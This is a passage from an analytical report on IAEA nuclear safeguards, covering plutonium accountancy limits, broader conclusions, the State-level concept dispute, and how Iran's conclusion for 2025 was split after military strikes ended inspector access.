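Several plants have since had large differences that took years to explain. At a Japanese factory making plutonium fuel at Tokai, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the process equipment, but could measure the deposits only to within about 15%. For 69 kg, that margin of error is more than one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the equipment opened. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning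 and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than Japan estimated had arrived in spent fuel since 1977. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the waste figures so precisely. This matters because a diverter could use unverified waste entries to bring the balance to any desired value, as the IAEA recognises in its glossary.

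Lyman reports no evidence of diversion in either case. The cases show that the agency could go years without resolving a difference of several significant quantities, despite a timeliness goal of one month.

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Less plutonium then passes through the plant between inventories, so the same 1% error amounts to fewer kilograms.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | One standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
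|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, a weekly balance would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg, and Miller agreed that it could. But stopping and cleaning out a large plant for a full inventory takes about a week. Operators who want frequent balances must therefore estimate the plutonium while it is still moving through tanks and pipes, a method called near-real-time accountancy. These estimates add error that the table leaves out. If the plant held 500 kg in process and the operator could measure it to 1%, the opening and closing inventories would together add about 7 kg of error, and the detectable weekly loss would rise again to about 24 kg.

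Slow theft is harder to catch. Someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take only 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel, but it helps much less if the errors are systematic, for example because a miscalibrated instrument is off in the same direction every week.

The British reprocessing plant Thorp offers evidence both for and against relying on material accountancy. Its operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for it, had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational in 2001. A pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The first warning came in March 2005 from the staff who kept the nuclear accounts, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. Accountancy did detect the loss,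 but far too slowly, even though the loss exceeded 20 significant quantities and nobody was trying to hide it.

The IAEA also watches for the removal of material. It treats accountancy as fundamental and adds containment and surveillance, using cameras, seals, and radiation monitors at the openings through which plutonium could leave. A monitor might detect an 8 kg theft that would not show up in the annual balance. In plants that handle large amounts, inspectors may be present continuously. They also verify the plant's design and test the operator's measuring equipment.

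This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the 263 kg that a state could quietly remove 200 kg, but it doesn't fully make up for what accountancy lacks. The agency resolves a doubtful seal or camera record by measuring the material again, and in a bulk plant the new measurement may be uncertain by many kilograms. Lyman adds that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited the system's success above all to open cooperation from Japan and the operator, which inspectors could not expect from a government diverting plutonium.

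Miller's 1990 calculation still holds up, since the 2022 glossary gives the same 1% standard he used. That standard dates from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But to detect a missing 8 kg from an annual balance alone, the operator in the example would need an error of about 0.03%. The finding of no diversion at such a plant therefore has to rest heavily on surveillance and design checks, and it is much harder to put a probability on those than on a sample of canisters.

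### What "no indication of diversion" establishes

The finding is evidence of no diversion, but its strength depends on how much inspectors measured. Ignoring measurement error, a clean result from the sample of 88 canisters cuts the odds that four are empty to a tenth of their earlier level, while a clean result from the sample of 11 cuts them to four-fifths. The Secretariat would use the same words in both cases, and readers cannot tell from the published Statement which sample it drew.

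A country can receive a finding of no diversion even if one of its plants has many kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF), provided that the evaluators attribute the MUF to measurement error or some other innocent cause. This caveat matters a great deal for a country that separates plutonium by the tonne, but hardly at all for one whose only nuclear material is fuel assemblies at a few reactors. The IAEA sends each state a separate statement of the MUF in its material balance areas.

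The IAEA acknowledges that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance", and aims for credible assurance and deterrence. A government considering diversion has to weigh the risk of exposure, and even a modest chance of detection may deter it. The agency regards this deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

All of these checks start from the state's own list, so inspectors need other means to find the forty-first drum in the shed.

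## Concluding that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use

To conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, the Secretariat gathers what information it can about a country's nuclear work and checks whether it is consistent. It uses this approach because inspectors looking for undeclared drums have nothing to sample from and no formula for how many to measure. A satellite picture may show a building that is missing from the government's map of a nuclear site, or a scientific article may describe experiments with uranium that does not appear in the country's accounts. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives both as examples of discrepancies that IAEA staff would raise with the government.

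The method works better when the staff have more independent pieces to compare, and an Additional Protocol (AP) supplies many of them.

### What the staff compare

The IAEA receives about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts each year, according to its 2014 figures, but only about 2,100 AP declarations, which cover activities and buildings that the accounts leave out. Staff can check one government's declarations against another's. For example, two countries that run a joint research project should both report it. Staff also compare the depleted uranium in a country's accounts with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding.

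The AP also gives inspectors "complementary access", the agency's term for visits to places that routine inspections do not cover. The model text requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. Inspectors at the fuel plant could therefore ask to see the shed on two hours' notice. The plant's staff could move the forty-first drum in that time, but removing every trace of uranium dust would be much harder.

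Inspectors look for such traces by taking environmental samples. Staff use computer models to compare the particles collected with the nuclear processes the government declared for that place. If the two do not match, staff check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere, and follow up with the government where necessary. Xinhua reported that the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, though that figure probably includes samples of nuclear material as well as dust.

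The IAEA can close a question without accepting that the activity behind it was innocent. In Iran, the agency asked about man-made uranium particles at a location that the government had never declared. Iran supplied information about them in 2023, and the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it did not change its assessment that undeclared nuclear work had taken place at the location.

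Satellite images help staff decide where to look. In 2014 the agency had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of these images. An image can show a new building or a road to an unexplained site, but a warehouse with a small laboratory inside may look like any other. Staff therefore also search scientific literature, patents, company websites and trade data. A government that hides a plant from inspectors may still have to buy parts for it abroad, so reports of refused purchases can also help. Staff receive about 150 of these reports each year, covering cases in which a supplier turned down an enquiry about nuclear equipment or material.

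Other governments volunteer information to the IAEA, including some that the agency describes as "collected through national means", which include intelligence. The agency reports that it found some of this information accurate and some not credible. It has used such information to follow up with several states, always approaching the state itself first, and resolved the concern in most cases.

### Tracing the routes to weapons material

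No agency could search a whole country for everything, so IAEA staff use acquisition path analysis to decide what to look for. They list the technically plausible ways in which that state could obtain material for a bomb.

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the simple example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. Such a state could take spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. Inspectors already monitor the spent fuel. To look for a secret plant, they could visit research institutes, take environmental samples there and follow the country's published research.

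The 2014 document works through a longer route for a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. Each step is relevant to one of the three findings the Secretariat needs for the broader conclusion.

| Step | What inspectors try to detect | Finding at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the declared conversion plant | Missing declared uranium | No diversion of declared material |
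| Make the uranium into targets for the reactor, in a secret workshop | Undeclared manufacture | No undeclared material or activities |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium | Misuse of the reactor | No undeclared production at declared sites |
| Separate the plutonium in a secret plant | Undeclared reprocessing | No undeclared material or activities |

Inspectors can catch a state by noticing any one of the four steps it has to complete. If they had an independent 20% chance of noticing each step, the state would complete the whole route unnoticed with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%, and inspectors would have a 59% chance of catching it.

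Inspectors can derive the 20% from a formula for a store of canisters, but nobody can do so for the secret steps. The Secretariat acknowledged this difference in 2014, saying it would keep expressing its effort at declared facilities as probabilities of detection but would describe the effort needed to find undeclared activity "in more general terms".

The IAEA has since made the planning more systematic, with a procedure it completed in 2024. Staff estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that evaluators working on different countries start from the same assumptions. Short routes, and routes through sensitive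 material or processes such as enrichment, receive higher detection goals. Staff then set a target for detecting each step and choose inspections and desk work to meet it.

The analysis covers what a state could do, not whether its government wants to do it. It also covers only nuclear material, not designing or building a weapon, although the agency follows up credible signs of weapons work and informs the Board.

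### What the staff must settle, and who approves the result

Before drawing the broader conclusion, the Secretariat checks that the government has submitted all required information and given inspectors the access they were due. Staff must also have dealt "appropriately" with every anomaly, discrepancy or inconsistency, and have found nothing that the agency judges would raise a safeguards concern. Applying these conditions takes considerable judgement. Inspectors can use a threshold of 8 kg to decide whether a plutonium shortfall is large, but they cannot use a number to decide whether an explanation for an unusual building is good enough.

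Several layers of review limit any one person's influence on the conclusion. The state evaluation group writes a report with findings and a proposed conclusion. Colleagues in its division review the report, and the division's director approves it. A committee for the whole safeguards department then examines it, and a separate section in the office of the department's head checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General. These reviews should catch the mistakes of a careless analyst or the bias of one with a grudge. They offer less protection against an assumption that the whole department shares, because all the reviewers work for the Secretariat, though auditors from outside the department examine its procedures from time to time.

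### Morocco's first broader conclusion

Morocco received the declared-material conclusion for 2023 and the broader conclusion for 2024. The agency keeps its evaluation confidential, but its general method gives an idea of what the staff had to cover.

Morocco has one small research reactor. The IAEA lists the risks for a reactor of this kind as a state removing fresh fuel, fuel from the core or spent fuel, or irradiating undeclared uranium to make plutonium. Accounting and routine inspections check for missing fuel. To rule out undeclared irradiation, IAEA staff had to use AP declarations, visits and the other sources to look for undeclared uranium and for anywhere Morocco might separate plutonium. The IAEA drew its new conclusion for 2024 because the staff had finished this work and found no sign of either, which doesn't imply that Morocco behaved differently from the year before.

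The wait for a first conclusion varies widely. The agency drew the first one for any country in 1999, two years after the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. But the number of states with a CSA and an AP but no broader conclusion rose from 54 in 2014 to 63 in 2025. Lesotho was the one state added for 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International noted, and Morocco was the one added for 2024. At that rate, the agency would need about six decades to reach the states still waiting. They include Vanuatu, the Comoros and other countries with hardly any nuclear activity, so a long wait is weak evidence that the agency suspects anything.

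The Secretariat draws the conclusion again each year, so a state can lose it, as Ukraine did. Other losses are harder to trace because the published lists include only the states that have the conclusion that year. The total was 74 in both 2022 and 2023 although Lesotho joined in 2023, so at least one other state must have dropped out.

Libya could plausibly have lost the broader conclusion after years of civil conflict. It had an AP in force in 2023 but received only the declared-material conclusion. But so did 61 other states, and the Secretariat gave the same reason for all of them, which was that it had not completed its evaluation. Someone reading a single year's Statement cannot tell whether a state has lost the broader conclusion or never had it.

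### Fewer inspections and a better reputation

A state with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, in which the agency combines its powers under the CSA and the AP and usually inspects declared facilities less often or less intensively. As the routes in the table show, a state that diverts spent fuel still needs a secret plant to extract the plutonium. If the staff are confident that the state has no such plant, detecting a diversion is less urgent, so they can check the fuel less often.

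For a state without the broader conclusion, the agency plans activities each year to cover every step of every plausible route. For a state with the broader conclusion, it can cover only some routes and steps each year, giving priority to material that the state could use directly in a weapon. Inspections at unpredictable times partly offset this reduction, because an operator who does not know the date must always be ready.

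The IAEA and the state must agree on practical arrangements before integrated safeguards can begin. In 2023 the IAEA applied them in 70 of the 74 states with the broader conclusion. The exceptions were Lesotho, Nicaragua, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. Canada moved early, with a tailored approach that dates to 2005, after its first broader conclusion, according to the programme of an IAEA symposium (2014).

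The savings for the agency look large. In 2014, 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75% of all safeguarded material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with a CSA but no AP held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. Per unit of material, the agency spent about 15 times as much on the states without an AP. Integrated safeguards don't account for all of that gap, because visiting a small stock costs nearly as much as visiting a large one, and the group without an AP included Iran, where inspections were unusually intensive.

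A weakness of this arrangement is that each year's broader conclusion supports lighter inspection in later years, so the Secretariat draws its next conclusions with less evidence from declared facilities. If it were wrong about a country once, it would have fewer chances to discover the mistake at those facilities. The yearly evaluation of other information is supposed to compensate, and the agency can increase inspections when something looks odd. In the latest round of revisions, the agency kept or reduced the expected number of visits for almost all the states concerned and raised it for a few.

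Governments also value the conclusion as a public mark of good standing. Japan's nuclear regulator publishes its own notice when the annual result comes out. The head of the UAE's nuclear regulator called the country's fourth consecutive broader conclusion evidence of its "unwavering commitment" to transparency and non-proliferation, according to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026). The Gulf News article says the conclusion confirms that "all declared nuclear material" remains in peaceful use. That is close to the wording of the weaker conclusion, though the article also mentions the absence of undeclared material.

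### The dispute over the State-level concept

From the late 1980s, the agency planned inspections using the safeguards criteria, which set the activities for each type of facility and material on the assumption that any state might be able to make a bomb. Two identical reactors therefore required the same inspections, even in different countries. Under the newer State-level concept, the agency considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together and tailors its work to them.

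Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other governments objected that judging a state as a whole would allow subjective judgement, unequal treatment and the use of intelligence supplied by a state's rivals. Under a tailored approach, a government could face more inspections and questions because an agency analyst found it evasive or because a hostile neighbour sent the agency documents about it, neither of which matters under the rulebook.

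The agency also relies on some of its members for technical help. In 2013–14, according to the UK Government's *UK Safeguards Support for the IAEA* (2014), Britain analysed 22 inspection samples for the agency, updated eight "State Profiles" with open-source information and helped develop acquisition path analysis. A government on poor terms with Britain might well ask what the profiles contained, although this help is not evidence of bias.

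In September 2012 the agency's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked the Director General to explain the concept. The 11-page report that followed in August 2013 left many Board members with questions. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with governments in the first seven months of 2014 and then produced a second document of about 60 pages.

Its answer on subjectivity was a closed list of six factors that may shape the approach to a state:

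- the type of agreement and the current conclusion
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the competence of its national accounting authority
- the measures the agency is able to use there
- the state's cooperation
- the agency's past experience in the country

The 2013 report said the factors were "not used to rate or grade States" and left out politics. Cooperation seems the easiest factor to abuse. The 2014 document tied it to things outsiders could in principle check, such as whether reports arrive on time and inspectors get their visas, but also to how responsive a government is to questions, which is more a matter of opinion.

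The Secretariat responded to the charge of unequal treatment by saying that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that results would differ because technical circumstances differ. This defence is reasonable, but treatment is still unequal because a state's current conclusion is one of the six factors. A state that already has the broader conclusion therefore gets fewer inspections than a similar state still waiting for it. Because the wait is so long, some of that difference comes from the agency's workload and not from anything the waiting state has done.

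On intelligence, the Secretariat stressed that very little of its information came from third parties, that staff checked the credibility of what did, and that the agency's Statute forbids them to take outside instructions. The small share is not very reassuring, because one accurate tip about a hidden plant, or one convincing forgery, can matter more than 700,000 accounting entries. Validating the material and asking the state about it before going further is a better safeguard, but an accused government may still have to answer a claim without knowing who made it.

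The Secretariat also promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not be used to get around a state's refusal to accept an AP.

Other governments had supported the concept throughout. The Vienna Group of Ten, a bloc of mainly Western states in NPT diplomacy, welcomed it as an "important advancement in the application of safeguards". The argument still continued at the General Conference in September 2014, where Brazil proposed adding a paragraph about the new document to that year's safeguards resolution, according to minutes published by the IAEA (2014). By 2024 the Conference was welcoming the document's clarifications in its annual resolution.

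The critics' concern about consistency seems to have been justified. In 2019 the Secretariat began a project, with help from Russian experts, to make path analyses for different states more consistent. It now describes the results as reproducible, which suggests that earlier analyses varied more than it wanted. How far the concept should extend is still partly unsettled. In 2014 the Secretariat planned tailored approaches for all states, but by June 2025 it had applied the refined method to only 45, all of which had the broader conclusion, and was still adapting it for the rest.

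### Whether the broader conclusion has ever been wrong

There appears to be no public case in which the IAEA gave a state the broader conclusion and later found that the state had been hiding nuclear activity in the same year. The best-known failures and disputes involved states that did not have the conclusion at the time. The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea came before the agency first drew it in 1999, and Iran and Syria have never been eligible because neither has brought an AP into force.

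This record is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it might seem. Governments choose whether to accept an AP, and a government with a secret programme has good reason to refuse, so the states that qualify are probably among the least likely to be hiding anything. The 2014 document reports that evaluating all the information about states had uncovered undeclared nuclear material and activities "in a number of cases". It does not name the states, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them held the broader conclusion at the time.

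## When the IAEA draws no conclusion, or only part of one

For 2025, the Secretariat drew no conclusion for 15 countries and only part of one for Iran. It had too little evidence in each case, but for different reasons. Three countries had no comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) in force, and 11 had one that suspended most inspections. North Korea lets no inspectors in. In Iran, war stopped the inspections, and the government then refused access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Inspectors also could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material, but Ukraine still received the declared-material conclusion.

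### Missing and outdated agreements

A country without a CSA is not obliged by any agreement to report all its nuclear material, and inspectors have no general right to visit. Three NPT members had no CSA in 2025, and only Equatorial Guinea may still lack one in force. According to the IAEA, the Board approved its agreement in the year to June 2025, with a revised small quantities protocol (SQP). The country therefore presumably has little nuclear material, and the gap in the agency's knowledge probably matters little, though nobody can check that until the agreement takes effect.

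The Secretariat announced in June 2024 that it would stop drawing conclusions for states with an original SQP, citing the limits of the old text and "the significant lapse of time" since the Board offered a revised one in 2005 (IAEA (2024)).

The limits dated from 1974, so they can't explain why the conclusions ended when they did. The other reason is that the Secretariat had lost patience. Governments had had nearly two decades to adopt the new text, which takes only an exchange of letters, and Grossi had warned them in 2020 that conclusions were becoming harder to draw. Withholding the conclusion corrected an overstatement and put pressure on governments that had ignored the Secretariat's requests.

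The pressure may have worked. The number of states with the old text fell by about three a year between September 2020 and the end of 2023, from 31 to 21, and then by five a year to reach 11 at the end of 2025. This is only modest evidence, because some of the 2024 changes may have come before the June announcement and the agency was also offering governments help with the paperwork. The small administrations that remain may have kept the old text only because changing it is a low priority.

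### North Korea

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Japan's nuclear regulator (原子力規制庁) notes that the IAEA again carried out no safeguards activities there in 2025 and could not evaluate the country. The IAEA follows the nuclear programme from outside, largely through satellite images. Its *Safeguards in 2025* lists maintaining "enhanced readiness to return to the DPRK" (North Korea), if the government asks, as one of the agency's aims.

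The IAEA draws no conclusion for North Korea, although there is little doubt that the country has put nuclear material into weapons. The Secretariat's annual conclusions cover only what it could verify, and it verified nothing there. A reader who looked only at the formal result would learn less about North Korea's nuclear material than from news coverage.

### Ukraine

The IAEA again did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, even though the Ukrainian government cooperates with inspectors, because of what the EU (2026) called conditions outside Ukrainian control. The problem goes back to 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion, though Russia had held Crimea and backed separatists in the east since 2014.

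Ukraine kept the declared-material conclusion in full, which is puzzling because that conclusion covers all of a state's declared material, and some of Ukraine's went unverified. For Iran, the Secretariat excluded the unverified material from the conclusion. Australia told the Board, in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), that the agency's field work had enabled it to draw the conclusion for Ukraine. Australia did not explain how the agency had dealt with the material that inspectors could not reach.

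The most likely explanation is that this material was less sensitive than Iran's, which included uranium close to weapons grade, and that the staff had other evidence about it. Ukraine's government also wanted inspectors to reach the material. If that was the deciding factor, the Secretariat considered a government's conduct when deciding how much evidence was enough.

Without the broader conclusion, Ukraine can't have the lighter inspections of integrated safeguards, even though nobody accuses it of anything.

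### How Iran's conclusion came to be split

Until June 2025, inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there. On 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. According to the IAEA's report of February 2026, the agency stopped inspecting as soon as the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

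War therefore caused the first gap, and the Iranian government's decisions then prolonged it. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for up-to-date design information on the damaged plants, but received neither. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. On 20 November, Iran declared the agreement terminated.

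The government did let inspectors into some facilities. The attacks had spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and by mid-February 2026 they had visited every unaffected facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that holds no nuclear material. But seven of the attacked facilities had contained declared nuclear material, and Iran neither let inspectors into those seven nor reported to them on the facilities.

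On 29 January 2026, the agency warned Iran by letter that without access, reports and declarations, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied on 2 February that aggression and continuing threats had made normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would make further cooperation possible. Grossi answered the next day that Iran's agreement obliges it to cooperate, and that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on eliminating "perceived threats".

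As it had warned, the Secretariat drew no conclusion in the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) for 2025, but only for material at some of the attacked facilities, including high enriched uranium. Declared material at the unaffected facilities received the usual favourable conclusion. Bloomberg saw the restricted report, and Odisha Bytes' *Report Challenges White House Claim That Strikes Fully Degraded Iran’s Nuclear Programme* repeats a sentence from it: "The Agency can't draw any conclusion regarding this nuclear material."

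Splitting the conclusion was more informative than withholding all of it, because it preserved what inspectors had established at a dozen facilities. But a reader who only counts facilities could underestimate what remains unresolved. The favourable part covers more facilities, including Bushehr, whose Russian fuel is enriched to only 4.5%, while the part with no conclusion includes the uranium most useful for a weapon.

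By the time the report reached the Board in June, the loss of access had spread from the bombed plants to almost all of Iran's declared facilities. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency had stopped inspecting for a second time. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. In its report of 4 June, the IAEA said that since its previous report it had not received information about any other declared facility or been able to visit one.

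The September and November reports brought little change. Inspectors had visited 12 unaffected facilities after the first attacks, but since February they had been to only one of them, Bushehr, which they inspected again from 12 to 15 September. The Jerusalem Post paraphrased Grossi as telling the Board that the agency had been "completely blind" to Iran's programme since at least June 2025, which goes too far given the earlier visits.

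In its report of 13 November, the agency encouraged Iran to "consider technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it* (2026). If they do not return by the end of the year, the Secretariat will have less evidence for 2026 than for 2025, and the favourable part of Iran's conclusion could shrink further.

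### Losing track of 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one.

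The agency estimates what Iran had in this stockpile when the attacks began in June 2025, and states that it has no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It has lost continuity of knowledge, meaning that it has no unbroken record from the June 2025 figure to whatever is there now. The Associated Press goes further than the agency when it writes that Iran "maintains" the stockpile.

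Satellite images cannot replace inspections. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

Even if Iran reopened every site tomorrow, inspectors could not simply resume where they had stopped. Suppose they found and measured 400 of the 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium. The missing 40.9 kg would contain almost 25 kg of uranium-235, or about one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had buried or scattered it, and that might well be true. Damage from the attacks could therefore hide a bomb's worth of uranium, much as measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. To rule out diversion,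 inspectors would have to search the rubble, test the surroundings for traces of uranium and compare what they found with the operators' records.

The new enrichment plant at Isfahan is a worse case, because the agency never had any knowledge of it to preserve. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report, in which the agency acknowledged that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is inside the Isfahan tunnels. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had also come under attack, but inspectors can't confirm this because they have never located the plant.

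### Can a state refuse inspection because it is under attack?

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reports. In November he argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

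Part of this is hard to dispute. The agency itself twice stopped inspecting because of attacks. Its General Conference has resolved that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 about the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA (2026)).

The claim that inspectors could not work safely at the bombed sites is weaker. *UN Watchdog Says Iran's Bombed Nuclear Sites Are Safe to Inspect* (Tirone, 2025) reported that Grossi considered contamination at those sites minimal and manageable with standard precautions. Iran also let inspectors into Bushehr at the start of June 2026, about five weeks after telling the agency of an attack there.

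Iran's agreement requires it to report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material. Iranian officials could write at least a preliminary report without giving inspectors access to the sites, so danger to inspectors does not explain the missing report either. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna called this report "the essential first step" in November 2025.

Iran does have a better reason for withholding an accurate account of where the uranium is, since it would give attackers a list of targets. In its November 2026 letter to the agency, Iran complained of "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential.

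The Board's demands make that worry more reasonable. In November 2025, it asked Grossi to report the locations and quantities of Iran's enriched uranium, and to send his reports to the Security Council as well. The United States, which had bombed the sites five months earlier, sits on both bodies.

The agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". It has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when deciding how to carry out inspections, and it did so in the Cairo agreement. On this view, a threat can justify changing the inspection procedure but never stopping inspections. That seems to be the right reading of Iran's obligations, and Iran itself professes a "firm commitment" to resume full implementation when conditions permit. But Grossi cannot promise that nobody will bomb a store after his inspectors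 have confirmed what is in it, and he has no authority over the governments that might.

Iran's offers also suggest that it is using access partly as a bargaining chip. In February, it made access conditional on an end to the threats. In September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If a deal could open the sites, access is not physically impossible, although a deal might also remove the danger.

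The charge of blaming the victim fits the summer of 2025 much better than the period since. The attackers interrupted the inspections and made ordinary accounting impossible. Iran then chose to send no report for more than a year, probably partly because it feared another attack and partly because it wanted to keep some leverage.

### Three sentences about Iran

News coverage of Iran often treats three different statements as if they meant the same thing.

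| Statement | Who makes it | Material in question | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can draw no conclusion about the material | The Secretariat, in the SIR for 2025 | Declared material at some of the attacked facilities | Reports and access that let inspectors verify the material again |
| The agency is not "in a position to provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful" | The Director General, in reports to the Board | Possible undeclared material, and activities at places Iran never declared | Iran's help in resolving the open questions |
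| "The Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" | The Board, in its resolution of 12 June 2025 | Material that Iran has to place under safeguards, whether or not it declared it | A new finding by the Board |

The Board adopted its sentence the day before the bombing began, when inspectors could still visit the declared uranium, so the sentence cannot have been about the bombed plants. The Board was responding to a report by Grossi on undeclared material and Iran's limited cooperation in explaining it. The wording follows Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which allows the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council.

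In its letter of 29 January 2026, the agency warned in almost identical terms that it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. This warning was about declared material, and the reason for it was lack of access after the attacks. Someone who confused the two could easily think that the Board had predicted the loss of the 440.9 kg, or that the agency had lost track of it before the attacks.

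Grossi's statement that he cannot give assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful also predates the attacks, and it could remain true after their consequences are resolved. If inspectors got into every bombed site and found every kilogram of declared material, the Secretariat could again draw a conclusion about all of it. Grossi would still be unable to give the wider assurance, because the questions about undeclared locations would remain. His statement means more than that Iran has no Additional Protocol (AP) in force. Brazil has none either, but the agency has no comparable list of unresolved questions there.

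None of the three is a statement that Iran diverted uranium or is building a weapon.

### Is "no conclusion" neutral?

Read literally, the absence of a conclusion means that the Secretariat lacks the evidence to say whether the material stayed in peaceful use. That meaning is the same whether a government refused inspectors access or an invading army is blocking them.

What a missing conclusion suggests about a state's nuclear material depends on the cause. A government with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse inspection, so an unexplained refusal is some evidence of concealment. Foreign occupation of Ukrainian territory is no evidence about what Ukraine's government is doing, and an old small quantities protocol (SQP) in a country with no reactor is very weak evidence of concealment. Iran's case is harder to interpret. In peacetime, its refusal would be strong evidence of concealment,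 but a government with nothing to hide would also hesitate to reveal the location of its uranium to countries that had just bombed it.

The Secretariat partly makes up for this by adding remarks to the formal result. It described Iran's unverified uranium as a "proliferation concern" and found no grounds for such a concern in Ukraine. The phrase describes a risk without assigning blame. Ten bombs' worth of uranium in an unknown place would be a concern even if an earthquake had buried it. Western officials told Bloomberg that a secret Iranian move towards a weapon had become more likely than before the war. To raise the question of fault, the Secretariat has to say that the matter also concerns compliance, as it did for Iran.

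Governments do not treat a missing conclusion as neutral. At the June 2026 Board meeting, the EU and Australia both mentioned the missing conclusions when they urged states with old SQPs to change them. The Secretariat encouraged this by citing the long delay since 2005 as a reason for withholding the conclusions. Because a missing conclusion can now be read as criticism of a state that delayed, a state that loses its conclusion through misfortune may also appear to be at fault.

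The Secretariat could avoid that by giving such states the benefit of the doubt, but it tried something similar with the old SQPs and gave it up. A state that has done nothing wrong is better served by a missing conclusion with the cause stated beside it, as long as readers read the cause.

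## How an unfavourable finding becomes a determination of non-compliance

The Board of Governors determines non-compliance in a process that can start at any time of year and does not depend on the state's annual conclusion, which never records a breach.

### Two routes to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, drafted in 1956, sets out the steps. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not remedy the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask the state to return equipment and material. The agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member.

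These penalties date from a time when governments expected the IAEA to supply much of the world's nuclear material, which is why the article refers to a "recipient State". Losing that aid means little to a country that has built its own enrichment plants, so the important step today is the report to the Security Council.

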